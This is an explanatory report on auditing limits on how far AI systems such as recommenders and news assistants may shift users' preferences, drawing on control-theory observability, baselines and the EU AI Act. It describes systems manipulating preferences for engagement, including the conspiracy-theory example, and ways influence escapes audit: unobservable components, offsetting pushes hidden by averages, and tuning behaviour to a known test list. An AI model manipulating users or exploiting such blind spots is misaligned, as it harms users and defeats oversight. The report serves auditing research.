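# Observability of human preferences and the checking of limits on AI influence

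## Why a limit on influence depends on a hidden state

Observability is a term from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works can determine its internal state from a record of its inputs and outputs. Human preferences are an internal state in this sense, because nobody can see them directly and others must infer them from answers, choices and traces of behaviour. This has become a practical problem because people now use AI systems for months at a time, and such a system may change what its users want. A company, regulator or user who sets a limit on that change needs a way to check whether the system has kept to it.

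A news assistant picks and summarises stories for a person every morning for twelve weeks. It is subject to an influence bound, a stated limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. At the end of the twelve weeks, an auditor checks whether the assistant kept to the bound, using a log of the stories shown, a log of clicks, and perhaps a few questionnaire answers. If clicks on lurid crime stories have gone up by a third, the person may have picked up a taste for them from the assistant. But there may also have been a crime wave in the person's city, or the taste may have been growing anyway. And if clicks had stayed flat, the person might still care a good deal less about being well informed than in week one, because that concern never had much effect on clicks. To check a limit on preferences using a log of clicks, the auditor needs an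 account of how the two are connected.

### States, inputs and outputs

Control theory has a standard form for such an account, the state-space model. It has a hidden state x, an input u that acts on the state from outside, and an output y that someone can measure. Here x is the person's preference state, meaning the hidden quantities that fix how the person would evaluate options at a given time. The input is the week's selection of stories and the output is the week's clicks. Two equations connect them:

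x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t)) + v(t)

The first equation gives next week's state from this week's state and input. The second gives the measurement from the state, plus noise v. Each source of evidence, such as a survey item, a choice task or a click log, is a measurement channel with its own g. When the evidence is a set of choices, g comes from a choice model, which is an assumed rule linking a preference state to the probability of each choice.

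Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose a slightly more general version of this pair of equations as a common language for models of people and AI systems. Their version has a disturbance term in both equations to cover influences on a person other than the system, such as elections and illnesses. Their toy example is a viewer with a hidden attention span. At each step, half of the attention span carries over and the quality of the recommended video is added to it. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span, so without noise, an auditor who knows the quality can divide watch time by it to find the attention span. Few real cases are this simple, but inferring a state from a measurement always requires an assumed g. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the same two equations for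 users of online platforms, with recommended content as the input and purchases and dwell time among the outputs.

Many working recommenders have no equation for how preferences change. They fit a fixed set of numbers to each user and treat any change as error. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses what happens when such an algorithm serves users whose preferences are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still estimates the population's preferences correctly. This should worry an auditor more than it reassures, since the estimate can be correct partly because the users' preferences moved. An accurate user profile is therefore weak evidence that the user's preferences have stayed the same.

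In this report, "preference state" always means a state of the person. Engineers also use "state" for the summary of a user's history that the software keeps. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) points out that this recorded state does not accurately reflect the user's true preference, because what people click on depends on what the system showed them, what other people like and what is already popular.

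A person also has a belief state, which is what they take to be true about the options and the world, as distinct from how they value them. A reader who learns that an outlet invents quotations will stop clicking on it but still want accurate news. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models the two separately. In its model, the next world state, preference state and belief state depend jointly on the current three, the AI's action and the "interaction structure", which is how the system frames options and asks for input. The preference and belief states are both unobserved, so the system has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The paper also proposes a formal bound on influence, which has the same difficulty because it limits one of these unobserved quantities.

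### Steering a state and reading it

Two properties of a state-space model matter for influence: controllability, which concerns the inputs, and observability, which concerns the outputs. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's early definition, under which a system is controllable if some control action can bring any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. Gilbert also points out that if part of the state is unobservable, the system has modes of behaviour that nobody can detect by measuring the available outputs.

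Controllability and observability are mathematically almost symmetric, but a system can have either property without the other. Kalman (1963) showed that a system's input-output relation determines only the part that is both controllable and observable, and complained that many errors in the field came from treating the input-output description as if it were the system. The corresponding error with the news assistant would be to treat a complete log of stories and clicks as a complete description of the reader.

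Designers of assistants care mostly about controllability. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats recommendation as steering a user from an initial state to a target state through a sequence of recommendations, while preserving the user's choice. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) comes closer to a bound on influence because its design penalizes moving users far from an uncontrolled baseline. But the design uses state feedback, so the controller needs the users' state, or an estimate of it, as input before it can apply the penalty.

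If the assistant's stories cannot change a component of the preference state, the assistant cannot breach a limit on it, so it doesn't matter whether that component is observable. If the stories can change it and the clicks depend on it, the clicks give an auditor some evidence. But if the stories can change a component without affecting the clicks, an auditor cannot detect a breach from the clicks. This can happen without any intent to steer and without full controllability, because one such component is enough. In a 2024 review of formal models of content recommendation, Dean and colleagues found that most of the work aimed to anticipate or control effects on society and that monitoring had received much less attention. They also warned that some models contain constructs, such as a user's psychological state, that are hard or impossible to observe.

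*Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020) defines two starting states as indistinguishable if they lead to the same output at every later time. A system is observable if it has no such pair. An auditor who knows f and the inputs only needs to recover the starting state, because the first equation then gives every later state.

A system can be observable even if some of its quantities are never measured directly, as an example from the same survey shows. In the standard model of an epidemic, people are susceptible, infected or removed. Suppose that a health office knows the size of the population, the rate of transmission and the rate of removal, but records only the rate at which infected people recover or die. It can still work out the number of susceptible people, because that number affects how fast infections rise or fall. The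 method fails if nobody is infected, because the number of susceptible people then has no effect on what the office records. Similarly, a preference that no click measures directly might be recoverable through its slow effect on one that clicks do measure.

### Knowing the model, and knowing it well enough

So far we have assumed that f and g are known. That is a strong assumption for an epidemic, and a stronger one for a person's tastes. Identifiability concerns whether data can determine the model itself. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with unlimited data of the given kind. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) explains that an unknown constant in the model can be treated as a component of the state that never changes, which makes identifying the constant a special case of observing the state.

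Identifiability usually fails because a change in one parameter can be fully offset by changes in others. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) describes this pattern, in which the hidden variables shift, for instance by a scaling factor, while the output stays fixed. For example, if clicks equal liking multiplied by responsiveness (how readily a person clicks on things they like), then doubling every value of liking and halving responsiveness leaves the clicks unchanged. A shift in liking of 0.4 under one reading of the clicks is then a shift of 0.8 under the other, so the clicks can't show whether an AI's influence exceeded a limit of 0.5.

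Outside knowledge can repair the damage. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) notes that knowing the initial conditions often restores identifiability. In the case of liking and responsiveness it would: a trustworthy measurement of the reader's liking before week one, together with the first week's clicks, gives the responsiveness. (Whether a trustworthy measurement of liking exists is another matter.)

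Hamelin and colleagues stress that both properties assume noise-free data and an error-free model. Real audits have twelve weeks of noisy clicks, so they also face estimation error, the gap between the estimate and the true value that remains because the data are finite and noisy. Even when a component is observable in theory, a forbidden change in it may alter the clicks by less than they usually vary from week to week. The estimate's margin of error is then too wide for the auditor to tell a breach from compliance.

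The three problems call for different remedies. More data of the same kind, such as more logged clicks, reduces estimation error but does not reveal an unobservable component. That requires a new measurement channel whose output depends on the component. A new channel may also resolve non-identifiability, as may an experiment or outside information. If the auditor has assumed the wrong f, more data will make them more confident in a wrong answer.

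### Reward functions that change

Research on AI alignment arrived at hidden, movable preferences by a different road. The usual model there is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stands for what people want, and it never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of possible evaluating states of the person. The transition rule becomes

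T(s(t+1), θ(t+1) | s(t), θ(t), a(t)),

the probability of the next world state s and the next evaluating state θ, given the current ones and the AI's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another.

Carroll and colleagues' leading example is Bob, whom a system may or may not expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates the exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives in his state at each step, then over any horizon longer than two steps it gets the highest total by exposing him immediately and continuing. Someone who audited the system by its ratings would find one low rating followed by consistently high ones. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the person's state, θ, with the course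 it would have taken if the system had done nothing. By that definition, the system clearly influences Bob. But the comparison requires knowing θ, which an auditor cannot determine from the ratings alone.

A Dynamic Reward MDP has the first of the two equations above but not the second, the measurement equation, because Carroll and colleagues assumed that the person's reward functions and their dynamics were known. They acknowledge this as a limitation and argue, reasonably, that it strengthens their conclusion, since even full knowledge of how a person's evaluations change gives no neat answer to the question of which evaluations an AI should serve. But the same assumption removes the auditor's whole problem. They sketch how one might learn the possible values of θ and their dynamics from many people's histories, but they assume θ is observed in those histories.

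θ is also broader than a preference state. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state and let it include anything that affects a person's evaluations: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Their reason is practical. Existing methods for learning what people want pick up all of these together, so that a person who has just eaten breakfast appears to have acquired a dislike of breakfast. They think that hunger and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in the reward function, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate them out. For the news assistant the bundling has an awkward consequence. A limit on movement in θ would count against the assistant every time it told its reader something true and important, which is its job. A limit on the preference state alone avoids this, but then the auditor has to tell a changed preference from a changed belief, and clicks do not come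 with labels.

### The assistant in numbers

A version of the news assistant with two hidden quantities is enough to bring out most of the difficulties. Its numbers are invented. Let x₁ be the reader's liking for sensational stories and x₂ the weight that the reader puts on being well informed. The unit for each is one standard deviation across users at the start, counted from the average user. Time runs in weeks:

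x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + a x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + v(t)

Each week, x₁ and x₂ keep nine tenths of their values, and a times x₂ is added to x₁, where a may be zero. The clicks y, scaled to the units of x₁, equal x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The equations leave out any effect of the assistant's stories, which could change x₁, x₂ or both by an amount the auditor does not know.

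The baseline is the path that x₁ and x₂ would have followed without those pushes. The influence bound requires each to be within 0.5 of its baseline at the end of twelve weeks. At first, the auditor is assumed to know the 0.9, the value of a, and the size of the noise, which is more than any real auditor would know. Even so, the auditor has no direct measurement of x₂ and can learn about it from the clicks only through a.

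## Stating the limit so that it can be checked

The bound on the news assistant applies only at the end of week twelve, so an assistant could satisfy it even after changing the reader's preferences a lot before then. Suppose that in week one it raises the reader's liking for sensational stories to 1.0 above the baseline and then stops pushing, and the gap shrinks by a tenth each week. The gap stays above 0.5 for seven weeks but falls to 0.31 by week twelve, so the assistant passes.

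Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint that counts the weeks in between as well. It compares two policies, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions: π, the policy of the system under audit, and π₀, a baseline policy. Let E_π[θ(t)] be the person's expected preference state at time t under π, which is the average over all the ways that events might unfold. The influence at time t is the distance d between the expected states under the two policies:

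Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)] )

The system complies if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is a budget for the total gap up to time T, and δ is a cap on the gap at each step. In the example above, the weekly gaps add up to about 7.2, so the assistant would exceed both a budget of 6, which allows an average gap of 0.5 over twelve weeks, and a weekly cap of 0.5.

Kanwal and Tran want the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A cap of 0.5 allows an assistant to open the whole gap in one week, or even to move a reader from 0.5 above the baseline to 0.5 below it, a change of 1.0. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap changes from one week to the next. The budget also counts late influence less than early influence. A lasting shift of 0.4 that starts in week one uses up 4.8 by week twelve, while the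 same shift starting in week twelve uses up 0.4, though it may last just as long after the audit ends.

Kanwal and Tran leave most of the terms open: the parts of θ, the distance, the baseline, B and δ. They regard each as a modelling decision that involves empirical assumptions and normative commitments. Someone has to make these decisions before an audit can start, and some choices make the limit much easier to check than others.

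### Compared with what?

The easiest baseline to measure is the person's own starting point, because it requires only one good measurement before week one and no estimate of how the person would have changed without the AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses it as one of two reference points for judging a recommender, but calls it very crude, since people also change for reasons of their own.

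The news assistant's equations show that measuring a reader's shift from their starting point can be badly misleading. With no push from the assistant (a = 0), a reader whose liking for sensational stories starts at 2.0 falls back to 0.56 by week twelve. That counts as a shift of 1.44, nearly three times the limit, even though the assistant did not cause it. Another assistant might push just hard enough each week to hold the reader at 2.0. Its measured shift would be zero, but the reader would be 1.44 above where they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender trained on this measure alone would actively keep its users' preferences static.

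Carroll and colleagues' other reference point is "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes in the preferences of someone who could see all existing content, take it in, and choose freely. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers substitute a user whose recommender picks items at random. Random selection can still influence that user. If 60% of the available stories are about crime, about 60% of the stories the user sees will be too. In their simulation, the preferences of users with the random recommender also shift, in the opposite direction from those of users with recommenders optimized for engagement.

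A baseline of "no system at all" resembles the one in the Dynamic Reward MDP, which compares against a system that does nothing. It is less clean than it sounds, because whoever sets the limit has to specify what the reader would do in the morning without the assistant. They might watch television, or they might open a rival app that pushes crime stories just as hard, in which case the assistant will seem to have had no influence. Kanwal and Tran also worry that a no-intervention baseline works poorly where the person's existing path is harmful. For example, software that helps a gambler lose interest in betting exerts a lot of influence by this standard.

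For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. The auditor would then check whether the system moved the pupil differently from someone whose influence society already accepts, rather than how much it moved the pupil. But the distance from this baseline doesn't show the direction of the difference. If a good teacher would have given the pupil a lasting taste for geometry, software that leaves the pupil indifferent may be as far from the baseline as software that produces an obsession. Teachers also differ, and if the effects of two good teachers on the same pupil would be 0.6 apart, a limit of 0.5 around one of them would fail the other.

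None of these baselines is neutral, but those that real people can live under have a large practical advantage for an audit, because the auditor can measure those people, ideally after assigning them to the baseline at random. That rules out the reader who sees everything and leaves the random recommender, a named substitute or a named group of tutors.

### Which distance, and whose?

When θ is a list of numbers, Kanwal and Tran suggest the Euclidean (straight-line) distance or the sum of the absolute differences. If the assistant has moved both of the reader's preferences by 0.4, the Euclidean distance is 0.57, the sum is 0.8, and the larger of the two shifts is 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, the assistant passes only if the larger shift is the measure used. The unit also matters, because the news assistant's unit is one standard deviation across users, and the same limit therefore permits a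 larger change when users' tastes vary more.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) instead take the items that users chose under a recommender and score them twice, once by the users' current preferences and once by the preferences they would have had under the baseline. The "distance" is the difference between the two scores. It shows how much less users would have valued what they chose if the recommender had not shifted their preferences. In the simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by its users' current preferences and −1.09 by their baseline preferences, a difference of 8.58. For a recommender that looked only one step ahead, the difference was 3.70.

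This measure, however, is better suited to ranking recommenders than to limiting them, for two reasons. It ignores preference shifts on topics absent from the user's choices, and it can be negative. When Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences, its users' choices scored 5.28 by their current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, a "distance" of −0.93. Because the measure adds up differences over time, negative values in one period could offset positive values in another.

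The choice between individuals and averages probably matters more than the formula. Kanwal and Tran take the distance between *expected* states, so they average before comparing. For one person, the average is over the ways the twelve weeks could have gone. But an auditor sees only one of those ways for each person, so in practice the auditor has to average over people.

Suppose that all users would have stayed at 0 on some political scale, and that the assistant moves half of them to +1 and half to −1. The average under the assistant is

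½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0,

which is also the average under the baseline. Every distance measure gives zero between a point and itself, so the assistant has used none of its budget, yet every user has moved by twice the permitted 0.5. This is a realistic failure. An assistant that strengthens whatever leaning a reader already has would produce roughly this pattern.

Taking the distance for each person and then averaging gives ½ × |+1| + ½ × |−1| = 1, the right answer. But this requires each person's own baseline, and nobody can observe how a user would have turned out without the assistant. A compromise is to compare the whole spread of preferences in the two groups. That would reveal the split into +1 and −1, since the baseline group would still be bunched at 0. It would miss a swap, in which users who would have been at +1 end up at −1 and vice versa, because the overall spread would be unchanged.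 Separate limits for groups of users, defined by their leanings before week one, catch both patterns, provided the people within each group move in roughly the same direction.

### Comparing actions in a fixed context

If the auditor cannot determine the preference state, Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the distributions of actions that the two policies lead to in a fixed decision context. At the end of week twelve, for instance, the auditor could show the same front page of ten headlines to users of the assistant and to people under the baseline, and compare how often each group opens each story. Ordinary logs are not enough because the assistant chooses what its users see, so a difference in clicks may only reflect a difference in the stories shown.

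The auditor can count everything in this comparison without a choice model, but the result is no longer in units of preference. Suppose a person chooses between one sensational and one serious headline, and picks the sensational one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is how strongly they favour it. This is the logit model, the most common choice model. A shift in x from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, while a shift from 3 to 3.5 raises it from 95% to 97%. A limit of five percentage points would forbid the first change and permit the second, though the preference has moved equally far in both.

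The comparison also covers only the preferences that affect choices on that page. A reader who has come to care less about being informed might open the same headlines as before but fail to check a doubtful claim a week later. The comparison also detects changes of belief, such as a well-founded distrust of one outlet. Carroll and colleagues considered defining their own measures on behaviour so that they would not have to assume a choice model, but decided against it because they would have lost the structure of the underlying preferences.

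### The European Union's limit on behaviour

Legislators have mostly written rules about behaviour. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" how people behave. The ban applies only if the techniques substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice "that they would not have otherwise taken", and that choice causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. An amendment of July 2026 added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material but left this wording unchanged.

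The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples that show how far this rule is from an influence bound. In one, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. If it works, it may greatly change what its users want, yet the Commission places it outside the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm. In another, a well-being chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if this is reasonably likely to cause harm such as a heart attack, whether or not anyone's preferences have changed in a lasting way.

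A news assistant that made readers fonder of crime stories by ordinary ranking would probably not come near a breach, however large the shift, because it would use no forbidden technique and cause no significant harm that anyone could point to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give a reason for attending to technique: people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about what they are. They cite the draft of Article 5 as recognising this. A limit on distance alone does not take it into account, since it treats a shift of 0.4 through good arguments the same as a shift of 0.4 through hidden images.

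The legal rule still needs a baseline, since someone has to judge what people would otherwise have decided. It also depends on a person's ability to make an informed decision, which no log records. It is easier to apply because the standard of proof is lower. The Commission asks for a plausible causal link, and accepts effects that have not yet happened if there is enough indication that they are likely. Authorities usually consider the average individual in the group that the system targets, though they may look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This test comes from consumer law, where it is expressly not a statistical one. Regulators can therefore often argue from a system's design and existing science without estimating how far anybody has moved, whereas an auditor enforcing a limit of 0.5 needs that estimate.

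### If people construct their preferences when asked

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a preference state for the system to move. Many psychologists doubt that this is generally true. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a view, developed over two decades of experiments, that people often construct their preferences as they answer instead of reporting ones they already had. The evidence is that logically equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers. In a well-known case that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human ratings that developers use to train language models, draws on similar findings that people hold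 a range of considerations on a political topic and answer from whichever happen to come to mind.

This objection is more fundamental than one about noise, because noisy measurements still scatter around a true value. If people construct their preferences, there may be no fact about how much the reader values being well informed in week twelve until somebody asks, and then the answer depends partly on the question. The distance from the baseline would have no definite value either, so a better instrument would not help.

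The best reply is to redefine the state as a disposition. The state is then the list of probabilities that the person would give each response in each of a fixed set of contexts, where each context has its own wording, options and order. A patient might have a 70% chance of accepting the treatment when the doctor quotes survival and a 40% chance when the doctor quotes mortality. Together these figures describe something definite about the patient, though neither is the patient's "real" preference, and an AI system can change them. If the chances would have been 60% and 30% without the system, the system has added ten percentage points in both contexts, and the wording doesn't explain the difference because it is the same with and without the system.

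This reply fits much of what psychologists say about preference construction. *Values and preferences* argues that the dispute depends on what "constructed" means, since all preferences are constructed if the word only means sensitive to context. *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes how preferences often settle with experience, so experienced consumers vary less in what they find acceptable. The list of probabilities for something as familiar as the morning news may therefore be fairly steady from week to week.

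The redefinition fits less well where people have no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* separates constructed preferences, where variation in answers reflects a weighing of legitimate considerations, from non-attitudes, where it reflects no underlying view. Under the redefinition, someone who has never thought about zoning law and answers at random has a disposition of 50–50, and so does someone who has studied the question for years and is torn. If an assistant moves each of them to 90–10, both changes count as forty points of influence under the limit, though many people would say the changes are quite different.

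The redefinition has other drawbacks. The limit now covers only the contexts on the list, and a developer who knows the list can make sure its system behaves well in those contexts. Someone also has to choose the contexts and weight them. And because the responses depend on beliefs as well as preferences, the auditor has given up, at least for now, on limiting changes in preference alone.

Perhaps the most awkward drawback is that nobody can measure the whole list for one person. One answer is little evidence of a probability, and a patient who has just heard the survival rate will not respond to the mortality rate as if hearing about the treatment for the first time. The auditor has to test different contexts on different people and average the results, which brings back the problem of the users at +1 and −1. Averaging over contexts can hide a change in the same way. If the system moves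 the patient's probabilities from 70% and 40% to 55% and 55%, it removes the whole effect of the wording without changing the average.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for an audit, which depends more on comparisons between groups than on anyone's true preferences. But the resulting limit applies to how people respond in certain situations, so reporting compliance with it as proof that a system has not changed what people want would be misleading.

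### What the limit has to specify

A limit that an auditor can check has to settle each of these points. The examples are for the news assistant.

- What the limit covers: either named preferences with their units, or a named set of contexts and responses. For the assistant, it is the reader's liking for sensational stories and the weight they put on being informed, in standard deviations across users at the start.
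- Whether it protects each person, the average user, or groups defined in advance, such as readers who already lean towards crime news.
- The baseline, including what people in the comparison use instead, for instance a random selection from the same day's stories.
- The distance, with the weight of each component. The assistant's bound uses the larger of the two shifts.
- The dates on which it applies, and whether it restricts the gap on each date, the total over the period or the speed of change. It should also state whether measurement continues after the person stops using the system.
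- The permitted amount, which for the assistant is 0.5.
- Any changes that do not count, such as those that follow from learning something true, or those that the reader asked for.
- The rule for turning an uncertain estimate into a pass or a fail.
- The measurement channels, and the choice model that connects them to whatever the limit covers. For the assistant, the only channel so far is the click log.

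## Testing on paper whether the measurements can reveal a change

Before anyone has clicked on anything, an auditor can find out whether a click log could ever reveal a breach of the news assistant's limit. The auditor needs only two equations, one for how the reader's preferences change and one for how clicks depend on those preferences. With these, the auditor can check whether two readers with different preferences could produce identical clicks week after week. If they could, the audit needs another measurement channel or a different limit.

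### Stacking the readings

The check is short when both equations are linear. The state x is a list of n numbers. A matrix A turns this week's state into next week's, and a matrix C turns the state into a reading:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The equations here leave out noise, which comes in later, and known inputs, because the auditor can calculate their effect and subtract it. The first reading is C x(0), the next is CA x(0), then CA² x(0), and so on. Stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix O, and O times the starting state is the full list of readings. Two starting states give the same readings exactly when O times the difference between them is zero. The rank of O is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is n ("full rank"), only a difference of zero gives zero, so the readings determine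 the starting state. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, state this test and then relax it in a way that matters for limits on influence.

For the news assistant, A has rows (0.9, a) and (0, 0.9), and C is (1, 0), because clicks show only x₁, the liking for sensational stories. Two weekly readings give O the rows

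(1, 0)

(0.9, a)

The rows (1, 0) and (0.9, a) are independent unless a is zero. So for any nonzero a, two readings are enough to recover x₂, the weight on being informed, although no click measures it directly. A third reading would add no new information, because its row, (0.81, 1.8a), is 1.8 times (0.9, a) minus 0.81 times (1, 0). In any linear system with n state variables, every row after the nth is a combination of the first n, so if the test fails with n readings, it also fails with more.

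### Recoverable, but how accurately?

Suppose the auditor wants x₂ in week twelve and has clicks from weeks twelve and thirteen. Solving the two equations gives

x₂ = (y(13) − 0.9 y(12)) / a

Each reading carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is independent from week to week, the error in x₂ has standard deviation

0.1 × √(1 + 0.81) / a = 0.1345 / a

With a = 0.01 this is 13.5, in units where users' initial standard deviation is 1, so the auditor would get a more accurate estimate by ignoring the clicks and guessing the average. With a = 0.5 it is 0.27, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 0.53. Even if the estimate exactly equaled the baseline, the auditor could not rule out a shift of up to 0.53. The matrix has full rank in both cases, so checking its rank would not reveal that the estimates are this imprecise.

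This calculation understates the auditor's difficulty because it assumes that the 0.9, a and the baseline are known exactly, and that nothing influences the reader between the two readings. In practice, the second assumption means pausing the assistant for a week. A longer pause would help, up to a point. The table gives the margin of error for x₂ in week twelve, using the least-squares estimate from all the readings.

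| Weekly readings without a push | a = 0.01 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 0.03 |

With a = 0.01, even an infinitely long record would be too imprecise to check a limit of 0.5. The effect of x₂ on the clicks shrinks as x₂ shrinks, so late readings add almost no information.

Averaging over people also reduces noise. If the limit applies to the average reader, two readings from each of about 2,800 readers would bring the margin down to 0.5 even with a = 0.01. But averaging does not remove a model error that all the readers share. If x₁ is 1 and each reader's true carry-over is 0.91 instead of 0.9, the formula adds 0.01/a to the estimate of x₂. This error is a harmless 0.02 when a = 0.5, but when a = 0.01 it is 1.0, which is twice the limit.

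The observability Gramian puts this kind of grading into a general form. It is the matrix

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

with one term per reading, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. For two states that differ by d, the number dᵀWd is the sum of the squared differences between their noise-free readings. W's smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value this number can take when d has length 1, so it measures how faint a trace the hardest-to-see change leaves. With two readings it is 0.13 for a = 0.5, 0.00006 for a = 0.01, and zero for a = 0. Some engineers use its reciprocal as an "unobservability index", which *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) credits to Krener and Ide. The index is about 8 for a = 0.5 and 18,000 for a = 0.01. These figures depend on the units of the state, so it makes sense to measure each preference in multiples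 of its own limit before comparing them.

Kang, Xu and Zhou (2022), in *The Observability in Unobservable Systems*, show that a noise-free test can largely hide such differences. They simulated a simple fluid along a line and trained neural networks to estimate its speed at one point from four sensors, placed in two different ways. Without noise, the typical errors for the two placements were nearly equal, at 0.0056 and 0.0066. With noise, they were 0.0225 and 0.0801. An index calculated from the Gramian had already shown a tenfold difference between the placements.

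### Duality, and changes that fade unseen

Kalman found an exact correspondence between steering a system and reading it. A linear system is controllable if the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on has full rank, where B describes how inputs enter the state. Transposing the observability matrix gives a matrix of this kind, so a system is observable exactly when its transposed system is controllable. In the transposed system, every influence runs in the opposite direction and the sensors become inputs. For the assistant, this means an input enters at x₁ and reaches x₂ with strength a, so it can steer both if a is not zero. A method for choosing where to apply inputs can therefore also be used to choose where to measure. The correspondence doesn't guarantee that the auditor can see everything the assistant can change, because the transposed system is different from the original.

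If a is zero, x₂ is unobservable, but it still shrinks by a tenth every week. Engineers call a system detectable if all its unobservable components decay to zero on their own. In a detectable system, an estimator can start with a wrong guess about the unobservable part and still converge to the true value.

The term "detectable" can mislead auditors, because a detectable system can contain changes that nobody can detect. Detectability gives some reassurance about a single push but none about repeated ones. If the assistant shifts x₂ by 1.0 once, the gap falls below 0.5 after seven weeks, whether or not anyone noticed it. If the assistant instead adds 0.1 to x₂ every week, the gap reaches 0.72 by week twelve, and with a = 0 the clicks are exactly what they would have been without these pushes.

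### When the limit needs only part of the state

A limit rarely covers everything about a person. *Functional observability and the design of minimum order linear functional observers* (Fernando, Trinh and Jennings, 2010) introduced a property that suits such cases and is weaker than ordinary observability. A system is functionally observable if the readings determine one chosen function of the state, such as a single component or a weighted sum of components. Ordinary observability is the special case in which the function is the whole state.

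The auditor extends the earlier test by writing the weights of the chosen sum as a row F and adding it to the bottom of O. If the rank doesn't go up, F is a combination of the existing rows, and the same combination of the readings gives the value needed to check the limit. With a = 0, O has rank one. Adding (1, 0) leaves the rank at one, so the auditor can check a limit on x₁. Adding (0, 1) raises it to two, so the auditor cannot check a limit on x₂ from the click log.

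An auditor can sometimes recover a sum without being able to recover any of its parts. Suppose sensational stories come in two kinds, crime and celebrity scandal, and the log records only the total number of clicks on both. If both tastes keep nine tenths of their strength each week, the rows of O are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), and the auditor can check a limit on the total but not a limit on the taste for crime. If the taste for scandal instead kept only half its strength each week, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), and the auditor could tell the two tastes apart by how fast they fade. Whoever writes the limit should do this calculation before settling on the wording. A limit on the total is worth having only if people care about the total, though it is tempting to limit whatever can be measured.

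Nobody knows the entries of A for a real person with much precision, but it may be reasonable to say which components affect which. Montanari and colleagues showed that this can be enough to establish that a target is recoverable. The components can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each one to every component it affects. If each target carries over to some extent from one step to the next, as preferences do, then a target is recoverable for almost all values of the entries whenever a chain of arrows leads from it to something measured. In their ten-component example, the target is recoverable because it has such a chain, even though another component has none and the system as a whole is therefore unobservable.

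This version of the test is perhaps too easy to pass, because it does not distinguish a = 0.01 from a = 0.5. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through goals and identity to abstract values. If values affect clicks only through the other three layers, and each link has a strength of 0.1, a change in values first reaches the wants behind the clicks three weeks later, at a thousandth of its size. The unbroken chain passes the test, but an auditor would have to observe clicks for a long time to detect the change.

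On the other hand, a single target can be much easier to estimate than the whole system. In the fluid simulation, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was about one ten-billionth, so estimating all 49 speeds was hopeless. Kang and colleagues then calculated the largest possible error in estimating single speeds, per unit of total sensor error. For a point between the sensors, it was about 4 after ten rounds of readings and below 1 after twenty. For a point further away, it was about 12,000.

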